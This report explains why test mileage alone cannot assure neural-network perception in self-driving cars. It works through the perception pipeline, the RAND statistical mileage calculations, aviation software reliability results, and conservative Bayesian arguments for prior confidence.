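# Why test miles alone cannot assure deep-learning perception

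## What "collecting miles" means for a learned perception system

A self-driving car's perception system turns data from cameras and other sensors into a record of the nearby vehicles, people, signs and lanes, which the car uses to choose what to do. Developers build much of this system from deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers (weights) that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Engineers cannot tell from the weights how a network will respond to a street it has never processed before, so when they have to show that the car is safe, they often cite the distance it has driven.

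*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) uses "collecting miles" to mean driving very large distances through many scenarios, on real roads and in simulation, and treating the results as evidence of safety. The paper calls this a "primitive" way to gain confidence in a system, for reasons related to how perception works.

### From a camera image to a planned action

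Suppose a camera photographs a street where a woman is about to step off the kerb. In the pipeline that Jha and colleagues take as typical, which Lin and colleagues outlined in 2018, the picture goes to two programs at once. An object detector locates the things in the image that matter for driving and labels each one, for example as "pedestrian" or "car", while a localizer works out where the self-driving car is. An object tracker then links each detection to earlier detections of the same object and predicts where the object will go next. It needs the earlier pictures because a person standing still and a person starting to walk can look much the same in one frame. Finally, a sensor fusion engine places the tracked objects and the self-driving car's position in a single coordinate system. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, feed into the same result.

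That result is the world model. It typically lists objects with the location, size, velocity, type and likely intent of each. It may also include a grid of the surroundings with the probability that each square is occupied. The planner, the software that chooses the car's actions, uses the world model and not the picture. It can slow down for the woman at the kerb only if the world model contains her, which it won't if the detector missed her and no other sensor detected her.

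Mistakes can also arise between the stages. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona although its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. As Jha and colleagues recount from the accident investigation, radar first classified her as a vehicle, and lidar then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier track to predict her path, so the tracker never established where she was going.

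Current cars divide the work less neatly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a second, trained on language as well as images, that helps with unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights had become impossible to maintain at scale. The newer design still has a world model, and that model can still be wrong. It produces explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can check the car's plans against them.

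### Training examples in place of a specification

The object detector is usually a convolutional neural network, a type whose layers look for local patterns across an image. To train one, people first label a very large number of images, typically by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, write such a dataset as N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its labels. With weights w, the network assigns a probability p(y | x; w) to each possible answer y for an image x. Training searches for weights that make the following sum, the loss, small:

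L(w) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

The loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the labels that people chose. An optimisation procedure changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, until the network reproduces the labels with high accuracy. Developers then test the network on images kept out of training. According to Willers and colleagues, training extracts a set of correlations between pixels and boxes.

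Developers can train a perception system without stating what a pedestrian is. Conventional safety engineering starts from such a statement, a specification, and checks the finished program against it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) asks, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" It cites evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that people also need examples. Developers turned to learning because it works on problems that they cannot specify.

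The training data therefore stands in for the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the data an "implicit specification" and adds that nobody knows how to make it mathematically precise. Salay and Czarnecki consider it a poor substitute because a specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, whereas a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. A model's agreement with its training data also proves little, because training produced that agreement. They reviewed the checks in ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of automotive software, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that about half of the verification and testing methods cannot be used without a specification.

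Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on the streets after many of the datasets were assembled. A network trained on such data would generally label the rider a pedestrian. This would violate no written requirement, though a scooter moves much faster than someone on foot. The researchers also point out that the usual loss weights every example equally. Mistaking a person for a piece of road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the network will reflect this only if the developers build it into the training.

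Engineers can write requirements for the data instead. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which argues for the safety of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, does this in some detail. For instance, every training image with a pedestrian must contain exactly one, and the data excludes heavy snowfall because the system is not meant to operate in it. Such requirements restore some discipline, but they don't specify what the network will do with a new image.

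### Assurance, and the conditions attached to it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. The claim must quantify "rarely", for example as once in a million demands. They define a failure as any departure from what the designers specified or what people implicitly expect. For a pedestrian detector, there are mostly only implicit expectations. Engineers express the failure rate per demand, per hour or per mile. For comparison, human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles.

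A high score on a test set is not assurance in this sense. Scores are averages, and the common ones don't weight mistakes by how much harm they could cause. Willers and colleagues note that missing a pedestrian 500 metres away counts the same as missing one directly in front of the car.

A failure rate also means little unless someone states where and when it applies. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work, including the kinds of road, the places, the weather and the time of day. Freeways in daylight would be a narrow ODD. Developers who build a system for highways are not claiming that it will work on mountain roads.

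A safety case brings these pieces together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top-level claim ("this car is safe enough to carry passengers in this city") into smaller claims and supports each with analysis, tests or operating experience. Miles can be one item of evidence among many, but the argument from collecting miles uses them as the main evidence.

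### Why a plan is easier to check than a world model

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared has a braking distance of 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres. If the world model puts a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a short conventional program can confirm that braking now will stop the car in time, and it can reject a plan to carry on at the same speed. A real checker also has to allow for reaction times, wet roads and the movements of other people, but it still uses physics and traffic rules that engineers can write down. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such software can often guard the car's actions even when a neural network proposes them.

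If the pedestrian is on the road but missing from the world model, the same program does the same arithmetic and approves the plan to continue.

To catch that error, the checker would need a second account of the street that does not share the first one's mistakes. An unmanned aircraft that only has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can get an independent account of its position from an ordinary navigation system. This is much harder for a car among pedestrians, because a simple sensor-based account is crude and one built by another neural network has the same assurance problem as the first. Fusing several sensors helps, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers now do it much better than in the 2018 Uber car, but nobody yet knows how to assure the result.

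Jha and colleagues ask that any action that is safe according to a car's world model should also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold, so their standard accepts a model that adds a pedestrian who is not there, even though the car may brake unnecessarily. However, the car has no instrument that measures whether its model meets this standard.

### Who relies on miles, and why

Driving avoids this difficulty because nobody has to define a pedestrian or understand the network's weights. It tests the whole system, including its sensors and software, on real streets, and it measures outcomes that people care about. Traffic also produces situations that no test engineer thought of, and people can compare the resulting number of crashes per million miles with the rate for human drivers.

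By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In a post that month, it said there is "no substitute" for such miles, since human supervisors and simulations can smooth over unusual situations without anyone noticing. The company reported in December 2025 that its cars had more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But it does not rest its case on road miles alone. In the August post, it also said that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and described large-scale simulation and a separate layer of software that checks each proposed trajectory.

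In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), Tesla expected worldwide regulatory approval to require something like 6 billion miles. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He was joining a dispute in which Tesla shareholders had dismissed Nvidia as a competitor because they thought it would be far behind on real-world training. Tesla reports its mileage in shareholder letters, so investors too have come to treat the total as a measure of progress. The fleet passed 10 billion miles later in 2026, with human drivers supervising, but Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) cautioned that this did not mean the cars were about to become driverless.

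Musk's figure refers to miles as training data, whereas assurance requires miles as evidence about the finished system. A billion miles of recordings may well improve a detector without showing how often the improved detector fails.

Some regulators set mileage thresholds as well. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones in each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without. A light vehicle therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial driverless service, a two-thousandth of Waymo's total. This low threshold looks more like an entry requirement than statistical evidence of safety, and California also asks for a structured safety case. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a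 United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also require several kinds of evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

### The case against miles, in three claims

Jha and colleagues distinguish rare failures from systemic faults, which affect a large region of the input for long periods. A detector that cannot recognize red cars, for example, has a systemic fault. They think a few million simulated miles through representative scenarios could give reasonable assurance that no systemic faults remain. But they object, on three grounds, to using miles to establish that the rare, dangerous failures are rare enough.

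1. The miles needed are too many. Jha and colleagues cite estimates, including one from the RAND Corporation, that run from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles.

2. Rare cases escape the miles that developers do collect. A corner case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system may handle wrongly. There are very many kinds of them, and together they form a "long tail" that is not rare at all. Willers and colleagues judge that capturing these situations by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours.

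3. The network does not do what its designers intended, and adversarial examples show it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong answer, though a person would still read it correctly. Small printed patterns stuck to a traffic sign can have this effect. Jha and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the network's correct answers are fragile in general, with or without an attacker.

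The claims need separate treatment because different evidence bears on each. A large enough fleet could in principle drive enough miles to overcome the objection about quantity, and Waymo's total is already near the bottom of the range that Jha and colleagues cite. More driving also uncovers more of the rare situations in the long tail, though it is less obvious how anyone would know what remains. The claim about adversarial examples is about how the network works internally, and a vulnerable network could maintain a good driving record for a long time.

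## Calculating how many miles a safety claim needs

To claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, a developer first needs accident rates for human drivers. The RAND Corporation's study, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), uses the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It then calculates how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to support various claims about these rates. Readers can repeat these short calculations for any other rate.

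### A test without a single death

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile it drives, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of completing one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and its chance of completing n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. If the fleet has driven n miles without a death and Rⁿ is tiny, a car as dangerous as F would hardly ever have produced this record, so the tester can reject the idea that the car is that dangerous. For a confidence level C, Rⁿ must be no larger than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

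n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. This leaves a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

n ≈ 3 / F

If F is the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the claim requires 275 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

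The total depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, it falls to about 64 million miles, and at 99% it rises to about 420 million. A confidence of 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would get through the test without a death only one time in 20, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe.

The shortcut can also convert a number of miles driven without a death into an upper limit on the death rate. Ten million such miles show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3 in 10 million, a limit more than 27 times the human rate. A car that matched human drivers would have a 90% chance of such a record, and a car ten times as deadly would have about a one in three chance. Fortune (2016) reported the RAND researchers' warning that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions, which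 is plainly right for deaths.

The 275 million miles are a lower bound, because many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the test. A car 20% safer would cause 2.4 deaths on average over that distance, with only a 9% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When someone dies during the test

A death doesn't end the calculation, but it makes the test longer. The tester now needs a distance N at which a car as dangerous as F would cause k deaths or fewer only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula:

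C = 1 − Σ [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] R^(N−i) (1 − R)^i, summed from i = 0 to k

When k = 0, this formula reduces to the one for a test without deaths. For larger k, a computer can find N by trial and error. The table lists N for the human death rate at 95% confidence.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

One death therefore adds 160 million miles, or about seven more years for the fleet of 100 cars.

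The figures assume that the tester fixed the distance and the permitted number of deaths in advance. A developer who plans for 275 million miles, has one death and then continues to 435 million gives the car a second chance to pass. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass that two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise its chance of passing. Judging a mileage claim therefore requires knowing when the developer chose the stopping point.

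### Measuring the rate and comparing it with people

A test without deaths puts an upper limit on the death rate but gives little idea of the rate itself. Estimating the rate requires observing deaths. If a test produces x deaths, chance would make the count vary by about √x between such tests, so a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. An estimate within 20% therefore needs (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars.

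Regulators may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car is better than people. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The value z₁ protects the public by limiting the chance that the test wrongly declares the car better, and it is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The value z₂ protects the developer by setting the test's power, the chance that a car that really is better will pass. For a car 20% safer than people, a test with 50% power (z₂ = 0) takes about 5 billion miles, and one with 80% power (z₂ = 0.842) takes about 11 billion. The study contains both figures, so readers need to know which power was used for each.

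The formula for the required miles divides by the square of the difference between the two death rates, so proving a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. A car 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A car that halved the death rate would still need more than a billion.

People would die in such a test even if the car were safe enough to pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) estimates about 43 expected deaths in the 5-billion-mile version. It also repeats the calculation with Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief about the fatality rate, and finds that the required distances are prohibitive under every method it compares.

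Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treat human drivers' fatality rate as exactly known. One year's deaths give only an estimate of that rate, which also changes over time and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the number of miles needed.

### Choosing which harm to count

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times as common. In Kalra and Paddock's results, the miles needed shrink by roughly the same factors.

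| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, for a car 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles is above every figure for injuries and crashes and below every figure for deaths. The warning about 10 million miles is also too broad, because driving roughly that distance would give a good chance of proving that a car with half the human crash rate crashes less often than human drivers.

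A claim about crashes supports a claim about deaths only if the car's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes, and a new kind of driver may well have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes. A car that almost never scrapes a bumper but, on rare occasions, fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them at full speed could have a very low crash rate but a high fatality rate.

The human figures for minor harms are also less reliable. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which would put the true human rates at 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that logs every minor contact and compares its total with reported human crashes will make its car look worse than it is. Deaths are much harder to overlook, but a safety claim about deaths needs the most test miles.

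### The older result for aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars, when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this requirement to the rule that no such failure should be expected in the life of an aircraft type, which for modern airliners means 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) makes the same point about active safety systems in cars, where showing fewer than one death in a billion hours takes some multiple of a billion hours of testing.

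Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record allows an engineer to predict. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. Its chance of running another t hours without failure is then e^(−λt). An observer with no prior opinion can begin by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After the test, high values have become less plausible, and Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over this density gives

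P(another t hours without failure) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for n hours without a failure has an even chance of running another n without one. For a 95% chance of getting through the next n hours, it must already have run for 19n hours without a failure. If it failed once during the first n hours, the chance of another n hours without a failure drops from one in two to one in four.

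The same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same bound the rule of three gives. The even odds come from applying the same evidence to the next period of use. They may surprise a manager who regards a long test without failures as near-proof of safety. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an engineer can claim much more than this only by starting with strong, well-founded confidence in the program.

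In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would wait to see one failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

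Developers repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program has become. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to data from an experimental program and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Returns diminish because developers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones.

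A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that every software update, perhaps one a week, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. The strictest response would be to restart the count from zero after each update, but then a fleet that updates weekly would have no hope of driving enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Keeping all the old miles assumes that the update changed nothing important, which the mileage itself cannot show.

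Butler and Finelli found that 16 days of testing would be enough for their target if a program received only one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A perception component doesn't fit this exception, because it processes several images every second. But computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation now makes very large numbers of tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator is faithful and correctly judges each result as a success or a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. That limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

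Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the 1993 results, which rule out demonstrating extreme reliability by testing alone, but not more modest claims.

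### How much safer than people?

The number of test miles needed depends on the target death rate. If no one dies during the test, showing with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles. A target ten times stricter takes 2.75 billion miles, and one a hundred times stricter takes 27.5 billion.

The argument for a modest target is that people also die while safer cars are delayed. Roughly 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote, so cars only 20% safer would save over 6,000 lives a year if they replaced all human driving. They warn that failing to recognise a safer car in testing could needlessly prolong the risks of human driving. They also mention a looser standard that could take fewer miles to test. Under it, society would allow cars that it expects to be better than human drivers, provided a test shows that they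 are at most slightly worse.

Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, said that making driverless cars ten times safer than human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough." Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, the hundredfold target is about 3 deaths per billion hours, which is close to the aviation requirement. The thousandfold target is stricter than that requirement.

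Bloomfield and Rushby base this on likely public reaction, citing an accident in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though they think the company's poor initial response probably contributed. One accident is weak evidence for any particular multiple, but it suggests that people won't judge these cars by average death rates alone.

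Koopman doubts that any single rate can establish safety. Human death rates vary with many factors, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. Even the RAND benchmark includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles needed. Koopman also lists harms that a net rate can hide, such as risk shifting from one group to another. For example, pedestrian deaths could rise even as total deaths fall.

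Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could openly accept a less demanding requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about acceptable risk. This seems more honest than announcing a hundredfold target and supporting it with a few million miles. That target requires 27.5 billion miles, which Americans, who drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, cover in three to four days. A mass-market fleet could eventually drive that far, but by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk the test was meant to measure.

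## Why conventional software needs fewer test miles than a neural network

Regulators certify airliner flight software even though nobody has tested it for a billion hours, and the safety record of airliners supports their decision. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to an observer who knows only a program's test record. Aircraft engineers have also examined how the program works.

### Confidence before the first test

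For example, an autopilot mode that holds altitude must keep the aircraft within a stated range of the chosen altitude. Engineers look for ways the mode could cause harm, such as pitching the nose down without a command, and add safety requirements to exclude them. They then write a specification of how the software will meet these requirements, and programmers write code to match. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks. Reviewers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code serving no requirement, such as the unused parts of a software library, can do no harm.

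DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, sets out this work as a list of objectives. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list. Engineers don't expect this work to find any faults, and would distrust the development process if it did. Rushby and his co-authors argue that the work is valuable because it raises the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a serious failure, in which case it will not fail seriously however long it runs.

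*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements themselves. For instance, nobody had properly addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Nobody has a good measurement of how probable it is that a certified program has no dangerous fault. Rushby and his co-authors proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators don't ask for a probability and instead accept evidence that developers followed good practice. The 95% in the example below is therefore a plausible judgement rather than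 a statistic.

### Adding a test record

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a judgement with a test record. It starts from only what an assessor can defend and takes the worst case for everything else. This report uses the version in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), with miles in place of "demands".

Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will survive any distance. If it has one, it fails with some unknown probability q in each mile. The chance of surviving a test of n miles is then

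θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance of surviving the test and another 10n miles has the same form, with 11n in place of n. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system which has passed the test will survive the next 10n miles. If x stands for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system passes the test, the result is

(θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value between 0 and 1 that makes the answer smallest, instead of assuming a probability distribution for x as an ordinary Bayesian analysis would. They also prove that spreading belief over several failure rates can never give a lower answer than the worst single rate.

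Values of x near 0 or 1 pose little risk. When x is close to 0, the fault causes failures so often that the test would almost certainly have exposed it. When x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it is unlikely to cause a failure in the next 10n miles either. For θ = 0.95 the worst value is about 0.78, which describes a fault that causes a failure roughly once every 4n miles. Such a fault has a good chance of going undetected in the test and will probably cause a failure in the next 10n miles. Even in this worst case, the chance of driving those miles without a failure is at least 96%.

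The table gives the guaranteed chance of no failure after n clean miles, for several values of θ and three distances.

| Prior probability of no fault (θ) | Next n/10 miles | Next n miles | Next 10n miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| 0 | no useful bound | no useful bound | no useful bound |

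Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the first row as a tenfold multiplier: given 95% prior confidence, a system that has run for n hours without failure will probably run for another 10n. Most of the confidence in that prediction comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that the system has no fault can be at least 95% sure, without any testing, that it will not fail over any given distance. Testing for n miles raises that figure by little more than one percentage point for the next 10n miles. It helps more over shorter distances, cutting the worst-case risk of failure in the next n miles from 5% to 1.3%.

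The bottom row differs from the even odds given by the same clean record because Littlewood and Strigini's observer began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this assumption only looks cautious. It puts so much weight on very high failure rates, which a short test easily rules out, that confidence builds up quickly. Without it, an assessor who is certain that a fault exists, and can put no limit on how bad it is, has to allow for a fault that causes failures so often that the clean test was extraordinary luck. This harsh standard doesn't make a clean record worthless, but any forecast from the record then depends on an assumption that the assessor cannot defend.

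A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system had a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit because it matches practice. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, people take it out of service and look for the cause.

### The same method applied to cars

No one could claim that a learned detector has no faults, because detectors make mistakes on test images all the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* therefore lets θ stand for the confidence that a whole car has reached some very low fatality rate ε. Suppose that ε is a hundredth of the human rate, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people, whose rate is p. The worst case is now a car only just more dangerous than p. Working through Bayes' theorem gives the required distance without a death:

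n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

This comes to 69 million miles with θ = 0.9, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, and 476 million with θ = 0.1. With θ = 0.5 the formula gives 273 million, close to RAND's figure. At 0.95 the distance drops to zero, because the developer already had the confidence that the test was meant to provide. No number of test miles can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

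A developer who claims a θ of 0.9 is 90% sure, before any testing on public roads, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The paper suggests that this confidence might come from safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that nobody can estimate how well such a monitor protects a particular car without studying the whole car, so the statistical demonstration takes just as much effort. The monitor also has to detect what is on the road, which is the original problem.

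If people die during the test, conservative inference requires many more miles than the classical method. In the RAND-style test with about 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles, while the conservative one with θ = 0.9 requires 79 billion.

It also offers a middle way between restarting the mile count after every software update and keeping all the old miles. Suppose version A has driven its required 69 million miles without a death, and engineers then release version B. If they are certain that B is no more dangerous than A, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. This is because the engineers had a strong prior belief that A was safe, but have only a weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves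 to another city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a move to an easier environment, and old evidence eventually stops helping there too. With 200 clean scenarios in the new environment, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raised the guaranteed confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levelled off.

The method also depends on what the developer logged. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or blocks each manoeuvre and can fail by blocking a safe one or allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not which error it made, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

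### Why training earns so little prior confidence

None of the three checking tasks for the autopilot transfers well to a network that detects pedestrians. Reviewers cannot compare a specification with the requirements, because the network has training images instead of a specification. Nor can they trace the code to a specification. The conventional code that runs the network is easy to review, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and the behaviour depends on millions or even billions of weights. An engineer who asks why line 212 of the autopilot exists can expect an answer that refers to a requirement, but the only answer for a single weight is that its value helped to reduce the loss. Reviewers also cannot show that nothing superfluous can do harm, because nobody can say which weights are superfluous.

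Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the detailed understanding traditional assurance needs is infeasible for most machine-learning components. This opacity might be temporary. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of a network do, and in June 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged progress in linking learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but judged it still some way short of what assurance requires. Their verdict is brief, the field is moving fast, and they were discussing neural networks in general rather than vision networks in particular. If researchers found a cluster that becomes active when a pedestrian is in view, that would help with debugging and be some evidence that the network has learned more than accidental features of the background. But it would not show that the cluster becomes active for every pedestrian the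 car might meet, including one carrying a large box at dusk, or that the later layers always respond to it correctly, and an assurance argument would need to show both. Interpretability could raise θ considerably if it came to support claims about all inputs of some kind, which is also the aim of mathematical verification.

Another possibility is to base the prior on measurements. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out to supply the prior knowledge that the earlier work on cars had left unexplained. Their method estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. It combines the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with tests of how often the label changes within a small region around an input. They tried it on simulated underwater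 vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method gives an error estimate for the learned component itself, which road miles don't provide. However, the estimate is only as good as the operational profile, which for a car in city traffic requires knowing how often rare situations occur.

A perception network is therefore not quite in the bottom row of the table. Test results, careful data collection and experience with earlier versions give its developers some grounds for confidence. But unlike aircraft engineers, they cannot yet defend a high θ for very rare failures, so they must rely more heavily on test miles.

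### Letting each period of safe driving justify the next

Even a good prior doesn't let an aircraft maker predict the whole life of a fleet. Rushby and his co-authors estimate that an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, but it may make 100 million or more over its life. They argue that certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a serious failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, a procedure known as bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year of service might total 100,000 hours, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough if the prior is strong.

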